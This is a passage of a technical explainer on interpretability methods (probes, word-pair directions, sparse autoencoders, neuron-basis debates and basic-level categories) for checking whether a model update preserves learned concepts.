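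Regions are worth trying when a linear probe does badly, since the concept may have a shape that a linear boundary doesn't fit. But the score that replaces TCAV's is only the share of a class's pictures that fall inside the region. Every zebra picture could fall inside the *striped* region even if the later layers ignored stripes. TCAV at least measures how sensitive the output is to the concept.

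### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Another way to deal with unwanted attributes is to choose examples in which they cancel out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as a factor of variation that one can change on its own. "King" and "queen" differ in gender but share a language and topic, as do "man" and "woman". A language model stores a vector for each word it can output. If the model represents gender as a direction, then subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" should give roughly the same direction as subtracting "man" from "woman". The average of many such differences is the concept's direction.

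Park and colleagues prove that this direction also works as a probe. Suppose the next word must be either "king" or "queen". Then

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = α λ · γ

where λ is the model's representation of the text so far, γ is the gender direction, and α is a positive number that depends on the pair. An ordinary probe can pick up attributes that merely go along with the concept. If a collection of French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to look for men. A direction built from word pairs such as "king" and "roi" wouldn't include that information.

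Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with seven billion parameters. For 26 of them, such as gender, the plural and English versus French, the differences between paired words lined up much better than differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method handles only concepts with two values that a pair of single words can express, which rules out truthfulness. One pair can also fit several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also different chess pieces. The proofs cover only the model's last layer, as Lee and colleagues note, while experimenters usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical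 Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as *animal*, and tested more than 900 of them in newer models.

A direction from pairs and a direction from a classifier are different kinds of object. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that they change differently when a model's internal coordinates change. In the earlier example of a layer with two units, the plain picture at (0, 4) and the striped one at (4, 7) differ by (4, 3), the same direction as the classifier's weights of (0.8, 0.6). If an update doubles every value of *b*, and the later layers halve it again before using it, every output stays the same. The difference between the pictures becomes (4, 6), but the classifier needs weights of (0.8, 0.3) to give the same scores as before. The two directions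 are now about 36 degrees apart.

A large angle between a concept's vectors in the old and new models does not show that the new model has lost the concept. In the example, both vectors turned, and the model lost nothing. Park and colleagues similarly argue that training constrains a model's representations only through its output probabilities, so the angles between representations are partly arbitrary. To test retention, an evaluator should refit the classifier on the updated model and compare accuracy rather than angles.

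### Concepts as hidden variables

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, beginning with the data, for why a model would arrange its concepts so neatly. It assumes that an unknown process first sets hidden variables, such as tense, topic and sentiment, and then produces text that fits them. Each variable is a concept and can take a limited number of values that people can understand. Tense, for instance, might be past or present.

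A model that has learned to predict the next word ought to have picked up information about these variables. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, its final representation of a text *x* is approximately

f(*x*) ≈ A · [log p(past | *x*), log p(present | *x*), log p(positive | *x*), …] + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The entries in the brackets are log-posteriors, the logarithms of how probable each value of each concept is given the text. If the text is "Yesterday she", the past might have a probability of 0.9 and the present 0.1, which gives entries of about −0.11 and −2.30. The representation is a weighted sum of all such entries, so one could in principle undo the mixing and recover the probability of each concept.

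The proof first assumes that the model's vocabulary is varied enough for differences between word vectors to span the whole representation space, which is easy to accept. It also assumes that the text almost completely determines the hidden variables. This is plausible for a long article but not for "The bank was", which leaves even the topic open. The third assumption, that the distribution of concepts barely changes from one possible next word to another, is the hardest to believe. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that each word involves only a few concepts, but replacing "king" with "queen" surely changes the probability of *female* a great deal. The theorem is better understood as an idealisation than as a description of real models.

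Liu and colleagues tested it by building a network that tries to undo the mixing without labels. Their standard of comparison was a set of classifiers trained on Park and colleagues' word pairs to estimate the log-posteriors directly. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the outputs of their best variant correlated with these estimates at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding concepts without labels, reached 0.6 to 0.7. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the standard comes from the theory itself. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the new method often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better on nearly all of eight further datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts.

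The definition is attractive for judging updates whether or not the theorem holds. A probability of 0.9 that a text is in the past tense means the same thing in the old and new models, even though the meaning of a coordinate of an activation vector can change between them.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Both concept activation vectors and directions from pairs depend on the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues trace its present popularity to a 2022 article by Elhage and colleagues, who claimed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee's group counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

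The claim is ambiguous between a strong version, that networks represent all features this way, and a weak version, that they represent some features this way. One good counterexample refutes the strong version, but none can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state a version precise enough to compute with. Take a layer with *d* units. The hypothesis holds for an activation vector a if

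a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

where the d's are directions from a fixed dictionary and the z's are their strengths. There must be far more directions than units (*c* much larger than *d*), any two directions must be nearly at right angles, and only a few of the z's may differ from zero for any one input. This is how a model could fit thousands of concepts into a layer with only hundreds of units. Fel and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINOv2, an image model.

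That version describes a whole layer. For a single named concept, Lee and colleagues propose a definition that suits an evaluator better. One fixes the model, the layer, the set of inputs, the correct labels *y*(*x*) and a tolerance ε. The model represents the concept linearly if there are weights W and an offset b for which

average error of W · emb(*x*) + b as a prediction of *y*(*x*) ≤ ε

where emb(*x*) is the layer's activation vector for input *x*. With ε = 0.05 and a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe has to get at least 95% of the inputs right. The claim is now easy to refute, and an evaluator can test it on both versions of a model with everything else held constant. Lee and colleagues keep it separate from the claim that the model uses the concept, which a probe can't establish.

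By this kind of standard, researchers have found linear representations of the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books, among other things. But in two language models, the relation between countries and capitals was linear while the relation between companies and chief executives was not. The linear relations tended to be those whose terms often occur together in the training data. An evaluator may therefore learn little from a failed linear probe for a rare relation, unless the same probe worked before the update.

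### Circles, spirals and spokes

Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for irreducible features, which no rotation or shift of the coordinates can split into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might not qualify, because a model could store them as two independent numbers. Dog breeds might not qualify either, because a model could give each breed its own direction and activate only one at a time.

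Some language models appear to have a concept of the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in order around a circle, and the months around another. They then altered these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results indicated that the models use them to solve problems such as which day comes two days after Monday.

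A probe for a single day can miss how a model arranges the days of the week. Suppose the days are equally spaced on a unit circle centred at the origin, with Monday at (1, 0). The nearest neighbours, Tuesday and Sunday, then have a first coordinate of about 0.62, so the rule "first coordinate above 0.8" picks out only Monday. If an update shuffled the other six days among their positions, the probe would still be right every time, but the model might no longer be able to count forward from Monday. To test whether a model has kept *day of the week*, the evaluator has to check how the days relate to each other.

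Models represent some concepts as circles, so not every concept is a single direction. Yao and colleagues point out that this is still consistent with linearity in a broader sense, because a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is as linear as a line. Engels and colleagues agree. Lee and colleagues also list stranger shapes. Some language models represent the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral, and a 2025 study found another spiral for the periodic table. An older type of network stored the position of a word in concentric layers.

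A circle of days does not show that the points between Monday and Tuesday mean anything, such as Monday evening or uncertainty about which day it is. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in three language models and found seven separate states. Moving an early activation around the circle at constant speed barely changed the output near each day but changed it quickly in between. In Llama 3.1 8B, neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart, while mentioning a time of day shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did. The model did represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the circle. Ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between days either.

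When a researcher fits a curve through a few averages, such as one for each day of the week, some points on the curve may not represent anything in the model. An update could therefore distort the curve between Monday and Tuesday without the model losing a concept.

### When the probe does the learning

Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of linguistic information in language models, from syntactic categories to sentence length. But a probe is a trained classifier, so when it succeeds, the model may have represented the concept, or the probe may have learned it from the labels.

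Even a linear probe can fit meaningless labels. In a space with *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can split *d* + 1 points into any two groups, except in special cases such as three points on a line. A linear probe can therefore almost always separate sixty pictures in a layer with 1,000 units, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. For this reason, an evaluator must score the probe on examples it hasn't seen. Keeping the probe simple also helps. Lee and colleagues mention a 2019 study of sentence structure that used a linear probe so that the probe couldn't learn to parse sentences by itself.

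Testing a probe on new examples doesn't always rule out memorisation, because the examples often contain familiar items. A probe for parts of speech is tested on new sentences, but most of their words also appeared in its training data, so it could have memorised that "bird" is a noun. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "bird" might always be a 2 and "sing" always a 1. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't have learned the random labels, so if the probe predicts them well in new sentences, it has memorised each word's label.

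Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 70% on the random labels, while a more flexible probe scores 97% and 92%. The first has a selectivity of 27 points and the second only 5, so the first probe's result is much better evidence that the model itself represents parts of speech.

The same idea works for pictures. When testing whether a model represents *white breast* in birds, an evaluator can also assign 200 species at random to two groups, train a probe to tell the groups apart, and test it on new photographs of the same species. If this probe succeeds, a probe for white breasts could also succeed by recognising each species and remembering its label. A stricter test leaves some species out of the white-breast probe's training and scores it only on those.

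The control is needed both before and after a model is updated. Suppose the *white breast* probe scores 95% both times, but the score on random groups rises from 60% to 85%. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, has fallen from 35 points to 10, so the probe's 95% after the update is much weaker evidence for the concept than its 95% before.

Control tasks don't show whether a probe is detecting the concept or an attribute correlated with it. If most of the white-breasted birds in the photographs are gulls on water, the probe may be detecting water, and it could still pass the control task by doing badly on random groups of species. To rule that out, the evaluator needs photographs of white-breasted birds on land and dark-breasted birds on water.

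## Units found without labels, and why their number is not fixed

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already thought of and found examples for. An evaluator who wants to check everything a model has learned, including patterns with no human name, would rather take the list of concepts from the model itself. The obvious candidates are its neurons, the single units whose activations make up a layer, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In the image model Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). If an update changed that neuron's behaviour, the evaluator couldn't tell which concept the update had damaged.

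### Superposition

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Take a layer with two units and three features, *beagle*, *stripes* and *snow*, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

beagle = (1, 0), stripes = (−0.5, 0.87), snow = (−0.5, −0.87)

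A photograph of a beagle produces the activations (1, 0). A later layer can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for *beagle* and −0.5 for the other two features, so a layer that treats negative scores as zero correctly detects only the beagle. A beagle in the snow produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, −0.87), and both features score only 0.5. If the beagle also wears a striped jacket, the three directions cancel out to (0, 0), and the layer gives the same output as it would for a picture with none of the three features.

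Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. This is a reasonable assumption for most concepts. Few pictures contain a beagle, for example. The interference is also much weaker in real layers, where the directions can be nearly at right angles. But superposition makes single units hard to interpret. In the example, the first unit's activation rises for beagles and falls for both stripes and snow.

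Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, so finding them doesn't prove that the network has more features than neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer's features are overlapping directions, researchers have to work out those directions from the activations alone. They do this by training a small second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

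f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the decoder, which has one fixed direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results. The full set of latents is called the dictionary. Training minimises

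loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty that pushes the SAE to use as few latents as it can. The researcher chooses both the penalty's weight λ and the dictionary size *m*.

Suppose an SAE for the two-unit layer has three latents, whose encoder and decoder directions both match those of *beagle*, *stripes* and *snow*. For a beagle, the layer's activations are (2, 0) and the latents' are 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2. For a beagle in the snow, the layer's activations are (1, −1.73) and the latents' are 1, 0 and 1. The correct two latents are active, but the reconstruction is only half as long as it should be, and the loss is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors over a huge number of activations.

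Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink every activation and lengthen every direction, which would avoid the penalty without making the list any sparser. The Top-K SAE, a popular variant, keeps only the *k* largest activations for each input and needs no penalty.

Researchers train an SAE without specifying what its latents should mean. They then look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and describe what these have in common, or have a language model do so. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial language model at the time, and found latents that people could interpret.

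### Dictionary size and "canonical" units

The researchers chose the number 34 million, and a different choice gives different latents. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found a latent for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one active on the letters in base64 text, one on the digits, and one on stretches that encode ordinary characters. This is called feature splitting. Similarly, an SAE with few latents might have one for dogs, while a larger SAE trained on the same layer might have one for beagles and another for boxers. Finding the *dog* latent still present after an update therefore gives an evaluator little evidence about whether the model has kept the concept of a beagle.

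Splitting would be harmless if it stopped once the dictionary was large enough, because that dictionary would then be the model's true list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones).

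To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum with one contribution from each latent. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's error, the latent has supplied missing information, and they call it novel. If the error grows, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now includes it twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classed a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE's dictionary.

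By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were missing from the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latent in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE left out much of the information about "make sure" rather than representing it more coarsely.

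Small dictionaries are incomplete, but the sparsity penalty gives larger ones a different fault. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as *blue square*. If the directions for *blue* and *square* are at right angles, rebuilding a blue square from two separate latents takes an activation of 1 from each, at a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them can rebuild it with an activation of about 1.41, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined latent, even though it adds no new information.

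To find out whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 latents, to rebuild the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. On average, it used four of its latents to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To test whether such parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of one latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

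This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that those parts are the real units. The second SAE had to describe 49,152 directions with only 2,304 latents, so it was bound to reuse parts whether or not GPT-2 does. It also left about 45% of the variation in the directions unexplained, and some of the parts are strange, such as Californian cities in the latent for the Android operating system. However, the parts the second SAE found closely resemble the latents of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, which is harder to dismiss.

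Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They tested two fairly small language models, and none of their dictionaries was near the size of Templeton and colleagues'. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

### Feature absorption and nested dictionaries

A latent can look like a general concept but stay inactive on some examples of it. David Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) illustrates it with an SAE that has a general latent for words starting with L and a specific one for the word "lion". The general latent may stay inactive on "lion". The sparsity penalty is again the reason, because if the direction of the "lion" latent already includes "starts with L", one active latent can represent both features.

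Suppose an SAE has a *dog* latent that is active on every breed except beagles, because a *beagle* latent has absorbed them. An evaluator who relied on the *dog* latent would conclude that the model doesn't represent beagles as dogs, although the layer still encodes that information. The pictures that activate the latent most strongly wouldn't reveal the mistake, since they would all show dogs.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, are meant to solve this. They contain dictionaries of several sizes, one inside the other. For example, the first 1,000 latents, the first 10,000 and all 100,000 might each have to rebuild the activations on their own, and the training loss adds up the errors at every size. The smallest dictionary has no room for a *lion* latent, so its general latent has to be active on "lion" to keep the error down. Hierarchical SAEs build in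 the relation between general and specific latents directly, for example by allowing a specific latent to be active only when its parent is.

These designs suit an evaluator well because they offer coarse and fine latents side by side. The number of latents is still arbitrary, because someone has to choose the sizes. Many concepts also don't fit into a tree. A penguin is both a bird and a swimming animal, and neither category contains the other.

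### What changes with the random seed

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same model and data, can still differ because training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, and only the seeds differed.

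Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. In the largest model they tested, Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

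Many of the unshared latents are interpretable, though some are noise. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent's description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other SAE responded to something quite different. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found.

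How much SAEs overlap between seeds depends on their design. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, found that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose confirm that SAEs trained with this penalty agree more than Top-K SAEs do, and they find that longer training increases the overlap. But larger dictionaries reduce it, and an evaluator who wants fine-grained concepts needs a large dictionary. They conclude that an SAE provides one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

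If an evaluator trains a new Top-K SAE on an updated model and finds that half of the old latents are gone, the update may not be the cause. Two SAEs trained on the old model might differ by just as much, so the difference between them is the baseline for comparing the two versions of the model.

### Concepts as sets

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes all these effects in the same terms. It defines a concept as a set of inputs, so *beagle* is the set of beagle pictures. Each latent also has a set, made up of the inputs that activate it. An SAE has learned a human concept to the extent that one latent's set, or the overlap between several latents' sets, matches the concept's set.

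In these terms, splitting replaces one large set with several smaller ones, and absorption removes from a general latent's set some inputs on which a more specific latent is active instead. A hierarchy consists of sets inside other sets. A polysemantic latent's set covers several human concepts, so whether a latent is polysemantic depends on which human concepts it is compared with. For example, an animal that looks like two concepts to us might be a single concept in the model.

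The definition makes it possible to prove which concepts an SAE could represent. A latent in an ordinary SAE (one that uses ReLU) is active on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single latent can separate a concept from everything else only if the convex hulls of the concept's inputs and of all other inputs don't touch. The convex hull of points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Several latents together can separate the concept as long as none of the other inputs lie in, or come arbitrarily close to, the concept's hull.

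The earlier classifier had tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The hull of the striped animals is the diagonal from the tigers to the zebras. It crosses the diagonal from the lions to the cows, so no single latent can represent *striped*. Two latents can, if one is active wherever *a* − *b* is less than 1 and the other wherever *b* − *a* is less than 1. The first excludes lions and the second excludes cows, so only the striped animals activate both. If the data also included plain horses at (0, 0), halfway between tigers and zebras, no number of latents would be enough, so a bigger dictionary can't fix every failure.

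The number of latents is a poor measure of how many concepts a model represents, because a concept can also be represented by a combination of latents. With 100 latents and at most two per concept, an SAE could represent up to 5,050 concepts (100 single latents and 4,950 pairs).

The theorems concern latents that could exist, but training may not find them, so Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on artificial points in a plane and then on real photographs. They used F1 to score how well the inputs that activate the latents match the concept. F1 reaches 1 only when the latents are active on all of the concept and nothing else. For a cluster of points surrounded by other clusters, one latent scored 0.41 and seven together scored 0.89. In the photographs, the best single latent for *tench*, a kind of fish, scored 0.45 in one SAE, while five combined scored 0.77. Top-K SAEs often did well with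 a single latent, because competition between latents gives each one a more complicated boundary.

They also tested 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a language model, using the first letters of tokens as concepts because these can be labeled exactly. For each letter, they took the most selective latent among those active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The set of tokens that activated this latent roughly matched the set starting with the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for *b* was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to have responded to a *b* near the start of a word or word part.

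Human hierarchies were also mostly absent from the latents. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", but of 58,104 such nested pairs, only 0.8% had latents whose sets of activating tokens were nested in the same way. Weekdays had their own latents, whose sets lay mostly outside that of the latent for *time*. In the cases of absorption that Zhang and colleagues examined, almost none of the absorbing latents had sets that were proper subsets of the general latent's set. Typically, half of the tokens that activated an absorbing latent did not start with the relevant letter. This counts against the simple picture of a child concept taking inputs from its parent, and against forcing latents into a tree. Zhang and colleagues suggest dictionaries in the form of lattices or graphs, in which a latent can have several parents.

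### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems. The developer fixes their number when building the model, and they don't depend on the evaluator's random seed. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves each neuron in place, so an evaluator can compare the same neuron before and after an update. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

Most of them study the MLP blocks of transformers, the design behind most large language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. A neuron in an MLP block adds one fixed vector to this stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which singles out individual neurons as units. No operation singles out the coordinates of the residual stream in this way, so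 Barez and colleagues see no reason to expect concepts to line up with those coordinates.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons and SAE latents on grammar. They gave Llama 3.1 8B beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much higher it scored "have" than "has". Then they looked for a small set of units, called a circuit, that accounted for this gap. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and checked how much of the gap remained. Suppose the model normally scores the right verb 4 points higher than the wrong one, and the gap is 3.8 points when only the circuit works normally and zero when every unit is set to its average. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 95%.

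About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE latents. Neurons had looked worse in earlier studies, partly because those studies measured the output of the whole MLP block, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed. But a circuit being small doesn't mean that each neuron in it is a concept. If it takes some 200 neurons to get singular and plural right, an evaluator can't check that concept by looking at one of them.

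Nick Cammarata helped to establish the original evidence for superposition, but now thinks that researchers misread it (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, October 2026). According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars in Inception v1 responded to a V shape they share. Cammarata attributes the confusing late layers of that model to its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the size and training data unchanged, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% have two related functions.

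Neurons that seem to have several functions often turn out to have started with one. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained the image model at many sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for particular kinds. So the grain of a model's neurons depends on the model's size, much as the grain of latents depends on the dictionary's size, except that the developer has already chosen the model's size.

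In November, Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) came to a partly similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but it can contribute to different things on different occasions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Whether that is one concept or two depends on whether we count the name or the things it refers to.

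Cammarata concedes that the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing", but doesn't think this matters much. It matters a great deal for judging an update, because nobody could report damage to only some of the neuron's uses without first deciding how finely to divide them. For example, an update that damaged only the neuron's contribution to questions about the Gospels would leave half of its uses intact.

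Many researchers remain unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. The essay is labelled a working hypothesis. Cammarata's colleagues have since supplied more systematic evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the expert blocks of a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. A second model, given a short description of a neuron, could tell passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, just as random photographs are when the concept is *beagle*. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

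*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, repeated the first test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Larger models therefore leave more neurons to interpret, even if each neuron is clear.

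The two camps may also be describing different places in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where information needs to be compressed much more, but not in the MLP neurons. If that is right, MLP neurons could be a good place to look for concepts, but studying the residual stream would still require SAEs or probes.

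The long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to break models down into components that people can interpret and to describe how these interact. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months. An evaluator can't count on anyone supplying a complete list of a model's concepts soon.

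### Reading a latent that looks like a concept

Suppose the twenty strongest activations of a latent in an old model all come from pictures of beagles. An evaluator then has reason to test the latent on labelled pictures, including some of boxers and other similar dogs. If it is active on 180 of 200 beagles and only 20 of 800 other dogs, the evaluator may conclude that this layer distinguishes beagles from other dogs, at least in pictures like these. The twenty strongest activations alone would not support that conclusion, because they leave out the beagles that the latent misses and the boxers that activate it weakly.

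The evaluator cannot conclude that *beagle* is one of the model's basic units, because a smaller dictionary might have had only *dog*, and a larger one might have had *beagle puppy* and *beagle on grass*. The latent's existence also doesn't prove that the model uses the information to produce its answers.

A missing latent is even weaker evidence. If no *beagle* latent turns up after the update, the evaluator should first train a few more SAEs on the old model with different seeds. If some of those also lack a *beagle* latent, its absence from the new model means very little. The evaluator can next try a combination of latents, since the overlap of *hound* and *white muzzle* may pick out beagles just as well. After that, a linear probe trained on labelled beagles and boxers is a more direct test than any dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,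 Part 2*, similarly found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Latents and neurons are most useful for suggesting concepts that the evaluator hadn't thought of. For example, if a latent in the old model responds to a type of lighting, the evaluator can collect pictures with and without that lighting and add it to the concepts to test in both versions of the model.

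## Choosing the grain and building the list of concepts to test

Most people who see a photograph of a beagle will say it shows a dog, rather than a beagle or an animal. Psychologists call *dog* a basic-level category, *animal* a superordinate one and *beagle* a subordinate one. The basic level is a sensible place for an evaluator to start, because most users will ask for things in basic-level words.

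### Why people say "dog"

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, explained this preference with cue validity, the probability that something with a given attribute belongs to a category. Barking, for example, has very high cue validity for *dog*. A category's score is the sum of the cue validities of its attributes. *Animal* scores low because animals have so little in common, and *beagle* scores low because beagles share most of their attributes with other dogs. *Dog* scores highest because dogs have a lot in common with each other and much less with cats or fish.

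The experiments mostly used household objects. In one, 200 students listed the attributes of things such as furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs. After seven judges corrected the lists, furniture as a whole had no attributes left. Chairs, tables and lamps had seven each on average, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs had only 0.8 more. In another experiment, students heard a name and then confirmed that a picture matched it. They took 535 milliseconds with basic-level names, 591 with superordinate names and 659 with subordinate names. When students could name pictures however they liked, they used the basic-level word in about 99% of some 1,600 answers, even when only a narrower name would have distinguished two of the pictures.

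These experiments didn't include breeds of dog, but a test of three-year-olds did include dogs. The children had to find the two pictures out of three that showed the same kind of thing. They were right 99% of the time when the matching pair was, say, two dogs, but only 55% of the time when the pair was a dog and a fish and the third picture was a car.

The basic level also depends on a person's expertise. Rosch and colleagues expected it to be *trout*, *oak* and *sparrow*, but the students they tested treated *fish*, *tree* and *bird* as basic. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts use subordinate names as often and as quickly as basic-level ones in their own field. A model for vets should therefore probably be tested on finer concepts than one that sorts holiday photos.

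Basic-level words such as *dog* are the ones users know best, but they may be the least sensitive test of whether an update did any damage. A model can lose several of the cues for *dog* and still recognise dogs, because many others remain. Beagles and boxers differ in far fewer ways, so a smaller change might be enough to make the model confuse them.

### Coarse and fine accuracy in current models

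There is weak evidence that models share the human preference. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested two models on 28,250 pictures from 565 basic-level categories, asking for very short descriptions. The basic-level word appeared in 60% of Llama 3.2's answers and 52% of Molmo's. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts, the figures fell to 54% and 49%, which fits what psychologists have found in people. But the study only checked whether one particular word appeared. An answer without it could have been narrower, broader, a synonym or wrong, so 52% hardly establishes a preference.

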